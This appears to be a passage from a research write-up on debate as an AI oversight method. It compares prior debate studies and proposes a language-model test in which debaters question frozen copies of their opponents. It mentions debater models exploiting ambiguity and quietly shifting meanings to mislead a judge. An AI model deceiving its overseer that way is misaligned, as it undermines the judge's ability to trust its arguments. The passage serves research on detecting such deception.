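None of these studies let debaters question frozen copies of their opponents, and none removed such a rule to measure its effect. They also didn't test recursion payments or penalties for contradicting an earlier answer.

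| Study | Questions to live debaters | Limits on changing position |
|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | From the judge | Answer fixed, but supporting claims could change |
| Khan and colleagues | From the judge, in one version | Answer fixed |
| Carro and colleagues | None in debates | Answer and general line of argument fixed |
| Kenton and colleagues | None | No rule against contradicting an earlier statement |
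| Elasky and colleagues | From the judge, in a pilot only | Position fixed |
| Jiang and colleagues | None | Answer fixed in debate, free to change in cooperation |

A basic test with language models would be easy to set up. Researchers could run the same debates with no questions, with questions to the live opponent, and with questions to a copy of the opponent that sees only the text up to the disputed statement. If the debaters wrote the questions in both of the last two conditions, any difference between the results of those two conditions would come from whether the answering model had seen the later debate.

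The choice of questions would matter more than the software. In Michael and colleagues' human debates, only 8% of wrong verdicts involved a question that depended on slight differences in meaning. A rule that fixes meanings could therefore have little effect on reading-comprehension questions like these, yet still matter for puzzles like the iceberg. The debaters would also need training or strong prompts to exploit ambiguity, because a frozen copy can't reveal a change in meaning if the debater never makes one.

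The test would also need about 900 independent debates per condition to detect a rise in accuracy from 80% to 85% by the usual statistical standards. Michael and colleagues spent months collecting 154 debates between people, but language models could produce thousands.
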